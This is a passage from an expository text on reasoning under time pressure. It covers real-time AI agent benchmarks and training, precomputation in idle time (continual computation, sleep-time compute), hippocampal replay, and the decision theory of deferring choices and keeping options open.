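| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With plenty of time, the planner does slightly better alone than as part of AgileThinker. AgileThinker's advantage appears under moderate time pressure, when a plan takes too long to finish but part of one is still useful. Under the most pressure, adding the planner can lower the score. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scored 0.48 alone and AgileThinker scored 0.42. The combination helps more in harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average fell from 0.89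 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

AgileThinker gets two models' worth of computation, which could explain its advantage. Wen and colleagues tested this by making the models take turns within a single budget. At medium difficulty and 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker's scores fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, and rose slightly in Snake. It still beat either model alone in all three games, so extra computation explains only a small part of its advantage.

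R1 was also tested with its reasoning cut off at the end of each step. It averaged 0.01 because it had usually not produced a move by then, so interrupting a reasoning model is not enough to make it an anytime algorithm.

AgileThinker also has to be tuned for how much of each step it reserves for V3. If the share is too small, V3 can't process the notes and finish its answer, but if it is too large, V3 starts too early to use R1's later reasoning and then sits idle. Out of 8,000 tokens per step, the best share was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

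### Training under a clock

A fixed share does not adjust to how busy the road is. Schneider and colleagues instead train a single model to decide when to keep reasoning and when to act, an approach they call real-time reasoning training. The model trains in the real-time loop and loses reward if a car hits it while it is reasoning. New observations enter its context as the environment produces them, even while it is reasoning. This addresses the stale-state problem, which arises when a loop adds observations only after the agent acts.

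The training also raises the time pressure gradually, so that the model can learn good play before it has to play quickly. The update interval starts at 1,600 tokens and shrinks every 40 training steps until it reaches its target at step 640. For a target of 50 tokens, each of the sixteen cuts multiplies the interval by $(50/1600)^{1/16}$, or about 0.81.

Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on Frogger and Snake. Each game had three training tasks and one held-out task. In the held-out Frogger task, the frog must cross the traffic and return to the exact square it started from. In the held-out Snake task, the snake must eat numbered items in order. They compared the result with four alternatives built on the same model:

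- a synchronous agent, trained in an environment that waits;
- S1, trained to reason within a fixed budget and then forced to act;
- a reactive agent, trained to move without reasoning;
- AgileThinker, using the synchronous agent's model.

At 400 tokens per update, real-time training and S1 performed about equally well. The next table shows how much of its reward each reasoning method lost when the interval shrank to 50 tokens.

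| Method | Loss on training tasks | Loss on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reasoning training | 18% | 31% |
| S1 | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Synchronous | at least 97% | at least 97% |

The clock's speed did not affect the reactive agent, which earned little reward at any setting. So a little well-timed reasoning helped even under heavy time pressure. AgileThinker's poor result is consistent with its earlier success, because here it used a much smaller model and had between a tenth and an eightieth of the tokens per step that it had in the tightest setting of Wen and colleagues' tests.

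In the held-out Frogger task, the agent with real-time training usually moved in time and avoided fatal moves, even at 50 tokens per update. It won 69% of games, losing 19% through inaction and 12% through bad moves. With the same 50 tokens, the synchronous agent lost every game because it was still thinking when a car arrived, while S1 always moved in time but made a fatal move in 76% of games. S1's fixed budget worked well when raised to 400 tokens, where S1 won 97% of games and the real-time agent won 95%, but at 200 tokens S1 won only 28%.

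Schneider and colleagues added the parts of the training one at a time in Snake to find out which ones mattered. The entries are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

| Tasks and tokens per update | Synchronous | + practice in real time | + observations during reasoning | + gradual time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, 200 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Training tasks, 100 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
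| Training tasks, 50 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Held-out task, 200 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Held-out task, 100 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Held-out task, 50 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time helped at every speed. Observations during reasoning helped mainly at 200 tokens, and gradual pressure made its biggest difference on the training tasks at 100 and 50 tokens. On the held-out task at 50 tokens, adding both observations and gradual pressure raised the reward only from 0.52 to 0.60, so learning to cope with extreme pressure did not transfer well to a new task. The experiment added these changes in only one order, so gradual pressure might do more or less for a model that receives no observations while it reasons.

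### Frontier models on a live clock

In late 2026, two benchmarks with almost the same name tested much stronger models. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. One website task is to win an auction before it closes without going over a price limit. The models could see the screen once a second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44% of tasks in its best run and 36% of tasks in all three attempts.

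A model can be late because it thinks too long or because its servers are slow. To separate these causes, Tang and colleagues ran six of the models on two more clocks. The paused clock stops while a model thinks, and the token clock counts one second for every 64 tokens a model generates. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. Slow servers were part of the problem, but both models also generated too many tokens for the time available.

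More reasoning effort helped all six models when the clock was paused. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% and raised that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from 24% to 36%. Tang and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to sort 2,326 failures from the real-time runs by cause. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 13% to acting when the model should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to missing a change. As an example of thinking for too long, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had ten seconds to move in the board game Gomoku, then took twelve and a half on its first move because it kept rechecking coordinates. The other 59% of failures had causes such as misplaced clicks, faulty logic or running out of time, so better timing alone would leave many tasks unsolved.

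Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six games, including Mario and Tetris. Models receive a written description of the game instead of a picture, and scores measure progress from 0 to 100. The paper mainly compares OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. When the games paused while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 43.9 and Jev 28.3. When the games kept running, they scored 1.5 and 13.5. Speed alone was not enough to do well. One model that answered in 0.4 seconds scored 1.7, and no model averaged more than 16.6 with the games running.

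The slow model could still help by thinking between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try other moves in paused copies of the games, and write instructions for next time. They kept the instructions only if these improved Jev's play on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on the test tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

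### From games to other work

The basic finding holds on more than one benchmark. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 visual minigames and ran each at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% at normal speed, 48% when the game ran sixteen times slower, 57% at sixty-four times slower and 75% when the game paused while it thought. Raising its reasoning effort from the low setting to the highest barely changed its pass rate at normal speed, from 8% to 9%, but raised it from 58% to 75% when the games paused. The games and controls were the same at every speed, so the improvement is good evidence that delay was the main cause of failure.

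The scores themselves carry over less well, because they depend on the speed of the model relative to its surroundings. A faster server could raise a model's live score without improving its decisions. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's service, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted roughly six minutes. A car that moves once per step would be much slower than real traffic. In Pan and colleagues' version of Snake, the snake would make more than 500 moves in that time.

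Games also favour quick reactions more than much other work does. Tang and colleagues had 27 people attempt the same tasks. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. On the website tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%, even though people could read the instructions beforehand without a time limit. A model that takes three or four seconds per decision can still do well when a task has detailed rules and the deadline allows several decisions.

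An agent can also hand over the fast part of a task to a program it writes. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. In a game with a moving keyboard, its script found the right keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. This is similar to Dean's robot, in which a slow planner writes a policy for a fast executor to follow. The approach works only if the planner can anticipate what the executor will need. Wen and colleagues found that programs written by R1 did fairly well in Freeway, which a simple search can solve, but poorly in Snake and Overcooked.

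Experiments in mathematics and programming suggest that new information can disrupt reasoning even outside a game that keeps moving. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted open-weight models partway through a problem. When they demanded an immediate answer, accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning already done, much as with an anytime algorithm. But models stopped early often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer. When the interruption was a correction that changed the problem, late corrections reduced accuracy by as much as 60%. Models made many of these errors because they doubted the correction or failed to work it into their reasoning. Adding a short instruction solved this on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones.

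Feeding observations into a model's reasoning helps only if the model can use them. Schneider and colleagues successfully trained one small model to do this in two simple games, but it is unclear whether the same training would work for a large model revising a program. Their training also starts with a slowly changing environment and gradually speeds it up. This is possible in a simulator, but not for a robot learning to cross a real street, where the trainers cannot slow the traffic.

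## Thinking ahead in idle time and reusing the results

Most agents have spare time between problems and can use it for precomputation, which is reasoning about a question before it comes up. A diagnostic program, for instance, may wait several minutes while a doctor carries out the test it recommended. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, proposed that the program use the wait to work out its next recommendation for each possible test result. The program already has a probability for each result, because it needed those probabilities to choose the test.

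In the general approach, which Horvitz calls continual computation, an agent divides all its computing time between its current problem and problems it may face later.

### Which question to prepare for

Suppose an agent expects one of three questions, A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each takes ten minutes to answer, and the agent has fifteen idle minutes before the question arrives. If question $i$ has probability $p_i$ and needs $t_i$ minutes of work, and the agent has already spent $s_i$ minutes on it, the expected wait for an answer is

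$$\sum_i p_i\,(t_i - s_i).$$

Each idle minute spent on a question cuts the expected wait, in minutes, by that question's probability. The agent should therefore finish A, the more probable question, before starting on B. Ten minutes on A cut the expected wait by 6 minutes and five minutes on B cut it by another 1.5, so it falls from 10 minutes to 2.5.

| Idle minutes on A, B and C | Expected minutes saved |
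|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 (most probable first) | 7.5 |
| 9, 4.5, 1.5 (in proportion to probability) | 6.9 |
| 5, 5, 5 (equal shares) | 5.0 |

Horvitz proved that this rule holds however long the problems are. A question that needs an hour of work comes before a slightly less likely one that needs a minute, because a minute of preparation on either saves a minute of waiting if that question comes up. The agent needs to know only the order of the probabilities. If delay is more harmful for some questions than for others, the agent multiplies each probability by the harm of a minute's delay. If delay on B were three times as harmful as on A, B would come first, with 0.9 against A's 0.6.

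### When answers improve gradually

The expected value of precomputation is the expected improvement in future performance from work done now. To calculate it, the agent multiplies the value the work would have for each possible question by the probability that the question will come up, then adds the results. Horvitz calls the rate at which this value grows its flux. For an anytime algorithm working on a question, the flux is the question's probability times the slope of the algorithm's performance profile.

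Suppose the agent must now answer each question the moment it arrives, with whatever answer it has ready. For each question, the first five minutes of work improve the answer's quality by 9 points a minute, and the next five improve it by 1 point a minute.

| Question | Probability | Flux, first five minutes | Flux, next five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
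| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent should always work where the flux is highest, which here means spending five minutes each on A, B and C. This equal split was the worst choice in the earlier table but is the best here, with an expected quality of 45 compared with 43.5 for finishing A first.

When returns diminish, following the highest flux is the best policy however long the idle period lasts. When returns increase, as with a calculation that is useless until it is nearly complete, the best plan generally depends on how much idle time the agent expects.

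The result also depends on the agent having to answer as soon as the question arrives. In an earlier example, an agent that lost 2 points for each minute of delay did best by thinking for about sixteen minutes. If it can keep thinking after the question arrives, it will do those sixteen minutes of thinking anyway, and each minute done in advance saves 2 points. Because this gain is constant, an agent with three questions of that kind and fifteen idle minutes should spend all fifteen on the most probable question.

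### Cutting current work short

An agent can also stop work on its current problem to prepare for the next. According to Horvitz, it should do so when the extra idle time adds more expected value than finishing the current problem would. Suppose the three questions from the first example are fifteen minutes away, and the agent could spend five of those minutes polishing its last answer. With only ten minutes left to prepare, it would save 6 expected minutes of waiting instead of 7.5, so it should polish only if the better answer is worth more than 1.5 minutes of waiting. If the next question were an hour away, the agent could polish its answer and still prepare for all three questions, so it would gain nothing by stopping early.

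Switching between problems may lose some value, as with the half hour of recall in the Tuesday example. If switching loses $C$ points and the old and new problems have constant fluxes $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, the agent should switch only if it expects the remaining idle time to exceed $C/(\psi_2 - \psi_1)$. After five minutes on A in the table above, A's flux is 0.6 and B's is 2.7. If switching loses 4.2 points, the agent should move to B only if it expects more than two more minutes of idle time.

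In *Investigations of Continual Computation*, Shahaf and Horvitz simulated an agent that keeps stored copies of web pages up to date. Most of the time, it produced 10–30% more value than an agent that waited for each problem to arrive. At some points it did worse, because it was working on future problems while current ones waited. Its advantage was greater when idle periods were longer.

### Shared steps and deadlines

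Questions often share steps. The probability that the agent will need a step is the sum of the probabilities of the questions that use it. If A, B and C all start with the same four-minute calculation, the agent is certain to need it and should do it first. It can then spend six minutes finishing A and five on B, which saves an expected 9.1 minutes instead of 7.5.

This gets difficult when some steps must come before others, since a valuable step may depend on several that are worth little by themselves. Shahaf and Horvitz proved that choosing the best set of steps is then NP-hard by showing that a method for solving it could also find a clique, a group of people in a network who are all friends. Each person and each friendship becomes a step, and the agent can do a friendship step only after the steps for both people.

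Deadlines can also make the most-probable-first rule fail. Suppose each answer is worthless unless it arrives within four minutes of the question. A ten-minute problem then needs six minutes of preparation, and any more is wasted. In fifteen minutes the agent can prepare for both A and B, which gives it a 90% chance of answering in time. If it finished A first, it would have only five minutes left for B, one too few, and its chance would fall to 60%.

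Choosing which deadlines to prepare for is again a knapsack problem, and so is dividing idle time among methods that improve irregularly. For the second problem, Shahaf and Horvitz give a fast approximation that always achieves at least 32% of the best possible value, and a slower one that always achieves at least 63%. On synthetic problems with deadlines, an approximate method came close to the best answer in a fraction of a second.

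### Sleep-time compute

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) applied precomputation to language models. A model often has the material for a task, such as a document or a codebase, well before anyone asks about it.

1. The model receives a context $c$ without a question.
2. While idle, it draws inferences from $c$, guesses what someone might ask, and writes a new version, $c'$.
3. When a question $q$ arrives, the model receives $q$ together with $c'$ and answers with a small budget of test-time compute.
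4. It uses $c'$ again for any further questions about the same material.

In one of the contexts, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The later question is how many starting sizes, up to 2,024 tokens, let Bob force a win. A model could work out beforehand that Bob wins when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five. It then only has to count those numbers when the question arrives.

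Unlike Horvitz's agent, the model doesn't calculate probabilities or fluxes. A prompt tells it to prepare, and it decides what might be useful.

Lin and colleagues tested the method by splitting mathematics problems into a context and a question. They gave 7,500 school-level problems to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 60 problems from AIME, an American competition, to o1, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. On both sets, models with a prepared context needed about a fifth of the test-time compute to reach the same accuracy, although o1 gained little. More computation during preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on AIME.

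When ten questions shared a context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. This includes the cost of preparation, but it assumes that a token generated while someone waits costs ten times as much as one generated in idle time. Suppose preparation takes 10,000 tokens and shortens each of the ten answers from 1,000 tokens to 200. If an idle-time token costs one unit, preparation lowers the average cost per question from 10,000 units to 3,000 under that assumption. If both kinds of token cost one unit, preparation raises it from 1,000 units to 1,200.

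Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate how likely each school-level question was given its context, and found that preparation helped more when the question was more predictable. The more predictable questions were also much simpler, however, so predictability may not explain the whole difference.

With a large test-time budget, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on the school problems without preparation. In a test on software changes involving at least three files, preparation also did worse at high budgets, though at low budgets it cut test-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5. The software test measured only whether the agent edited the right files, not whether its code worked.

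### Preparing for questions that are hard to predict

An agent that calls a search engine or runs a program has to wait for the result and usually can't predict it. *IdleSpec* (2026) adapted sleep-time compute to this setting and compared it with a second method, in which the agent spends the wait drafting some plans assuming the call will succeed and others assuming it will fail. When the result arrives, the agent can use the drafts or ignore them. The table gives average accuracy on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools, and FRAMES, a set of questions that require several searches.

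| Model | No idle work | Sleep-time compute | Plans for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.5% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

Sleep-time compute gave almost no benefit here and made Qwen worse. The original results came from problems in which the context strongly limits what the question can be, so the two findings don't conflict. The planning method's advantage comes from when it does the work. On GAIA's middle level, Qwen scored 31.8% with this method and 32.2% when it planned after each result, but planning afterwards used about twice as many tokens while the task was waiting.

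Conversations vary in how predictable they are. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models guess a user's next message and reason about it while the user was typing. When the real message arrived, the model kept its prepared reasoning up to the first point that no longer fitted. With Qwen3.6-27B, this reduced the delay by 52% in Twenty Questions, where most replies are yes or no, by 44% in simulated medical consultations, and by 24% in conversations about what a user wanted. Accuracy was slightly higher in all three. The users were simulated, and real ones may be harder to predict.

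The idle period also has to be long enough for the agent to finish thinking. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) tested models that reason while a person is still speaking. On school mathematics problems, a small, fast model could finish thinking before the person finished speaking in 88% of cases, and a slower model could do so in 52%.

Preparing in idle time achieves little when it isn't guided by a prediction of what the user will need. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant in 200 invented scenarios in which some of the user's needs followed predictably from earlier ones. Without idle work, the assistant took an average of 8.11 turns to cover everything essential. Background research with no prediction of the user's needs used about 70,000 extra tokens per scenario and reduced the average only to 8.04 turns. Research aimed at predicted needs used about 112,000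 tokens and reduced it to 6.91. A larger search budget let the assistant anticipate more needs, but the number of turns soon stopped falling consistently.

When an agent can't guess the question, it may do better to prepare something that helps with any question. In a made-up example from *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a processor receives a sports report over four seconds, then gets a question about it and has half a second to answer. If it indexes everything in the report, it always answers in time. If it guesses the question, it answers in time only when the guess is right, which is 60% of the time. But indexing takes 3.25 seconds of processing in all, while guessing takes 1.75 when the guess is right and 2.75 when it is wrong, so a processor with only 2.75 seconds available has to guess.

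Real systems fall at different points between these extremes. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* (2025) proposes storing complete answers to predicted questions, so that a correctly predicted question can be answered almost instantly. *Panini* (2026) instead turns documents into linked questions and answers that a model can combine later. Across six question-answering benchmarks, it had the best average performance and used 2 to 30 times fewer context tokens per answer than competing methods.

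### Reuse in people and animals

Amortisation, a term borrowed from finance, means spreading the effort of one piece of reasoning over many later uses. In amortised inference, a system learns a general mapping from observations to conclusions, so each new case needs only a quick calculation. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* compares this to a satnav that does complex planning the first time it finds a route and something simpler on later trips. Chess players may do something similar by storing a typical thinking time for each kind of position.

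Even when nothing has changed, a stored mapping that serves many cases usually fits each one a little worse than a fresh calculation would. *Everything Is Prediction* calls this loss the amortisation gap. An agent can limit the loss by using the stored mapping first and reasoning afresh when the case seems to need it. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* suggests that the visual system may work this way, with slower inference for scenes that are new or ambiguous, or when accuracy is especially important. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result.

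Memory can therefore save computation as well as store facts, and an animal may build some of it while resting. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rodent rests, these cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken, a pattern called replay. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* also describes sequences that represent places the animal might visit in future.

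Replay appears to be useful rather than just a by-product of rest. According to *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, disrupting the bursts of activity that carry it can worsen an animal's performance, and prolonging them can improve it. These results alone don't show whether replay is used for planning or for strengthening memories. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, found support for both, along with apparent inconsistencies in the data.

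An animal that learns the layout of a maze and only later discovers where the food is must combine the two pieces of information to find a route. Planning in advance would help. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes newer proposals that animals do some of this planning when they learn something relevant, before they face the choice. Researchers had long assumed that animals plan only once they face it.

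Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found signs that replay supports both planning and memory in people. Just before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, with no choice coming up, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. This later replay looked more like memory maintenance than planning, so the study is weaker evidence that people work out plans in idle time.

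In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) scanned people as they rested after studying 15 objects. The hippocampus replayed the objects they had remembered less well more than the others. An agent following the highest flux might do the same, since a memory that is already secure gains little from further work, but the experiment did not test that rule.

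### Wasted, stale and distracting work

Much precomputation goes unused even when the predictions are good. Horvitz used 95,000 page-to-page moves on the MSNBC website to predict which page a reader would open next. Fetching about fifteen pages in advance gave a 50% chance of including the right one, so at least fourteen went unused at the next click. This waste is acceptable when using idle capacity has almost no drawback. It is harder to justify for Hu and colleagues' assistant, which used about 93,000 tokens for each turn it saved. Zhang points out that preparing for one user on a shared server may also delay another.

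A prepared answer can also go out of date, and the risk grows the longer it sits unused. An agent should therefore prepare answers that may go out of date as late as it safely can, and give priority to work that will last. If a question has a 60% chance of coming up, and its prepared answer has a 60% chance of still being correct when it does, the agent gets a usable answer only 36% of the time. A question with a 40% chance of coming up and a stable answer is a better use of the same effort.

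When the same questions recur, a simple way to keep the answers current is to redo the work. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) describes a nightly job that reruns the previous day's 50 most common queries on fresh data, which takes about ten minutes. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that updates its answers to a fixed list of questions between arrivals of new data.

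When a premise turns out to be false, an agent can remove only the affected conclusions if each one records what it depends on. A summary is harder to repair because the premise may have shaped all of it without leaving a record. Zhang argues that the agent may then have to rebuild the summary from evidence that is still valid.

Preparation can also make an answer worse. Horvitz's models assume that further work never lowers the quality of a result, so useless preparation only wastes time. But a language model's preparation becomes part of its prompt, where irrelevant or mistaken notes can mislead it. Lin and colleagues suggest such distraction may explain why ordinary reasoning did better at high budgets. In their software test, agents that had prepared tended to edit more files, possibly including some they should have left alone. *IdleSpec* attributes Qwen's lower score to invented details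 in the notes it wrote in advance.

Preparation seems to help more when the agent is free to ignore it. In *IdleSpec*, Qwen answered 65.3% of the FRAMES questions correctly when it could treat its drafts as suggestions. When it had to follow them, it scored 57.3%, the same as with no preparation. The test used only 50 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

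## Postponing decisions and leaving plans partly open

An agent can precompute before a question comes up, and it can also defer a question that has already come up, deliberately leaving it open to settle later. A firm might defer deciding whether to hold a conference at all, or it might decide to hold one in May and leave the choice of venue until March. In the second case it has a partial plan, which fixes an end or some steps and leaves the rest for later.

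### Settling the outline first

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of partial plans. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack describe a woman who decides to pick up a book at a bookstore but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use. They call this structural partiality. A plan can also be temporally partial, covering some hours of the day and leaving others free.

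Fixing an end early makes later reasoning easier. Once the woman has decided to attend a meeting, she no longer has to compare every possible use of that hour. Her problem is now how to get there on time, and she can set aside options that would make her late. She can also plan the rest of her day around the meeting, and the other people attending can plan on her being there.

Bratman and his co-authors require plans to be means-end coherent, so an agent who leaves a plan partly open must fill it in, as time passes, with as much detail as she believes it needs to succeed. She can work out the means whenever she likes until the plan is in danger of failing without them, and then she has to. Leaving details open also avoids some conflicts. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves open how she will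 pay.

Planning everything in advance is rarely possible. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock imagines an agent that can distinguish only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation. A complete plan would have to give the best action for each of $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) possible situations. By contrast, thirty plans of ten steps each contain only 300 instructions in total.

Partial plans work less well when the open details affect the settled ones. In one of Pollock's examples, a delivery robot with a low battery has to decide where to recharge and whether to do so before delivering a package. Recharging first looks better until the robot picks a cheap station across town, where other errands would keep it all afternoon. If it had settled the order and left the station open, it might have chosen the wrong order.

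Other people also need to know which parts of a plan they can rely on. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, observes that mobile phones have accustomed people to rearranging their plans almost by the minute. People who miss a lunch date this way may claim to be filling in a loose plan, but the person left waiting sees it differently.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose option X yields either 100 or 0, with equal chances, and option Y yields 60 for certain. If the agent has to choose now, it should take Y, because X is worth only 50 on average. If it can first learn what X will yield, it takes X half the time and gets 100, and takes Y the other half and gets 60. Its expected payoff rises from 60 to 80, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses the agent less than 20.

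Now suppose the agent can't learn the answer for certain, but further thought will give it a conclusion that is right 80% of the time. If it concludes that X is good, X is worth 80 on average and the agent takes it. If it concludes that X is bad, X is worth 20 on average and the agent takes Y. The expected payoff is $0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 60 = 70$, only 10 more than the agent would get by taking Y immediately, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the payoff by less than 10.

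| Reliability of the conclusion | Expected payoff after waiting | Highest affordable cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 75 | 15 |
| 80% | 70 | 10 |
| 70% | 65 | 5 |
| 60% or less | 60 | 0 |

If reliability is 60% or lower, X looks no better than Y even after a favourable conclusion, so the agent might as well take Y immediately.

These figures also show why a partial plan can be better than either deciding everything now or deferring everything. Suppose X and Y are two venues for the firm's conference, and the firm will know by March what X is worth. If it leaves the whole conference undecided until then, speakers will make other commitments and the firm will lose 25. If it announces the conference now and leaves only the venue open, it will lose 5. Deciding everything now is worth 60, deferring everything is worth 55, and announcing now but choosing the venue in March is worth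 75.

### Free information

I. J. Good, who also proposed type II rationality, proved a general result about waiting for evidence in 1967. Good's theorem states that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility if the agent receives it before choosing. In symbols, with $a$ for the available acts and $e$ for the possible pieces of evidence,

$$E_e\big[\max_a E[U(a) \mid e]\big] \;\geq\; \max_a E[U(a)].$$

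The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act (80 in the example), and the right side is the value of choosing now (60). The left side can't be smaller because the agent can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done without it. The two sides are equal when no possible evidence would lead the agent to a better choice.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) sets out the theorem's conditions. The agent's acts must not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The agent must be dynamically consistent, so that it will later choose as it now thinks best. Its probabilities must also be well behaved when there are infinitely many possibilities. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make people worse off when others respond to it. For example, if someone takes a free medical test before buying insurance, insurers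 may then charge them more.

Philosophers disagree about how far the theorem extends. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not generally hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a belief that the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, notes that the usual principle favours free evidence over none but doesn't favour more informative evidence over less. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that agents should instead make their acts depend on the answer to a question, which makes looking first rational only when it is a way of doing so.

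### Waiting in order to think

The theorem does not apply neatly to thinking, because thinking produces no new evidence. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) gives the example of a locked safe containing a secret worth $1,000,000. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination seems valuable, but the standard calculation gives it no value because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret. A theory that includes computation does give it value. If the combination had 26 digits, knowing 20 would leave a million possibilities, which a machine trying one a second could test in twelve days. For the same reason, the agent might pay for a faster computer or a better algorithm.

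Thinking also takes work. News about X may arrive while the agent attends to something else, but an agent that waits in order to think gains nothing unless it does the thinking. (Whether a pause improves judgement by itself is a separate question.)

Thinking can do harm even when it uses no time or other resources, because an agent may misjudge how reliable its thinking is. Suppose its conclusions about X are right 55% of the time but it treats them as certain. It will take X whenever it concludes that X is good, and its expected payoff will be $0.5 \times 55 + 0.5 \times 60 = 57.5$, which is less than the 60 it could get without thinking. Good's theorem excludes this mistake by assuming that the agent gives evidence its correct weight.

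### Choices that are hard to undo

The value of waiting also depends on whether the agent can change its mind. Suppose it can take Y now and switch to X later for a fee of 10. It will switch only if X turns out to pay 100, which happens half the time and gains it 30 after the fee, so taking Y provisionally is worth 75. Waiting is then better only if it costs less than 5. If switching is free, the agent has no reason to wait. If the fee is 40 or more, switching never leaves the agent better off, and waiting is again worth up to 20.

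Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still build there later, but it can't restore the valley after building. If it expects to learn more about the benefits of each use, it should require a larger expected benefit from the project before building now, even if it is indifferent to risk. But the same reasoning favours acting early when waiting would cause the irreversible damage, such as the extinction of a species.

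An agent may also have to decide whether to respond to one change before the next arrives. Khan and Stinchcombe (2015), in *The Virtues of Hesitation*, study cases where responding is costly and a further change may make the response wrong. Waiting is informative only if the chance of another change in the next moment depends on how long things have been quiet. In one class of situations, delay is best only if that chance falls over time, and in another, only if it rises. In the first class, a firm facing a new regulation might hold off if most amendments come in the first few weeks.

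### Lapsed options and backlogs

Options can disappear while an agent waits. If there is a 25% chance that both X and Y will be gone, waiting to learn what X pays has an expected payoff of only $0.75 \times 80 = 60$, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. If the agent is waiting to finish its own thinking, which is 80% reliable, a one-in-seven chance of losing both options cancels the gain. If only Y might disappear, waiting for fully reliable news about X is worthwhile up to a two-in-three chance of losing Y. A refundable booking for Y would remove that risk, and is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss.

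Deferral can also recreate the overload it was meant to relieve. Suppose an agent works eight hours a day and receives ten hours of decisions each day from Monday to Thursday. If it puts off two hours of work each day, it has eight hours left for Friday, which it can finish if nothing new arrives. If Friday brings another ten hours of decisions, the total is eighteen hours. If the deferred work consists of four decisions, and the agent needs half an hour to pick up each one again, the total rises to twenty. If ten hours of decisions arrive every day indefinitely, the backlog grows by two hours a day, and the agent has to drop some decisions or accept rougher answers.

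Partial plans can cause a similar pile-up when their details share a deadline. A traveller who leaves the route, the packing and the currency until the last possible moment must deal with them all on the morning of departure. Bratman and his co-authors' design lets an agent fill in details earlier, when it has spare time. The agent should start with details it expects no news about, since waiting won't help with them.

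### The wine that always improves

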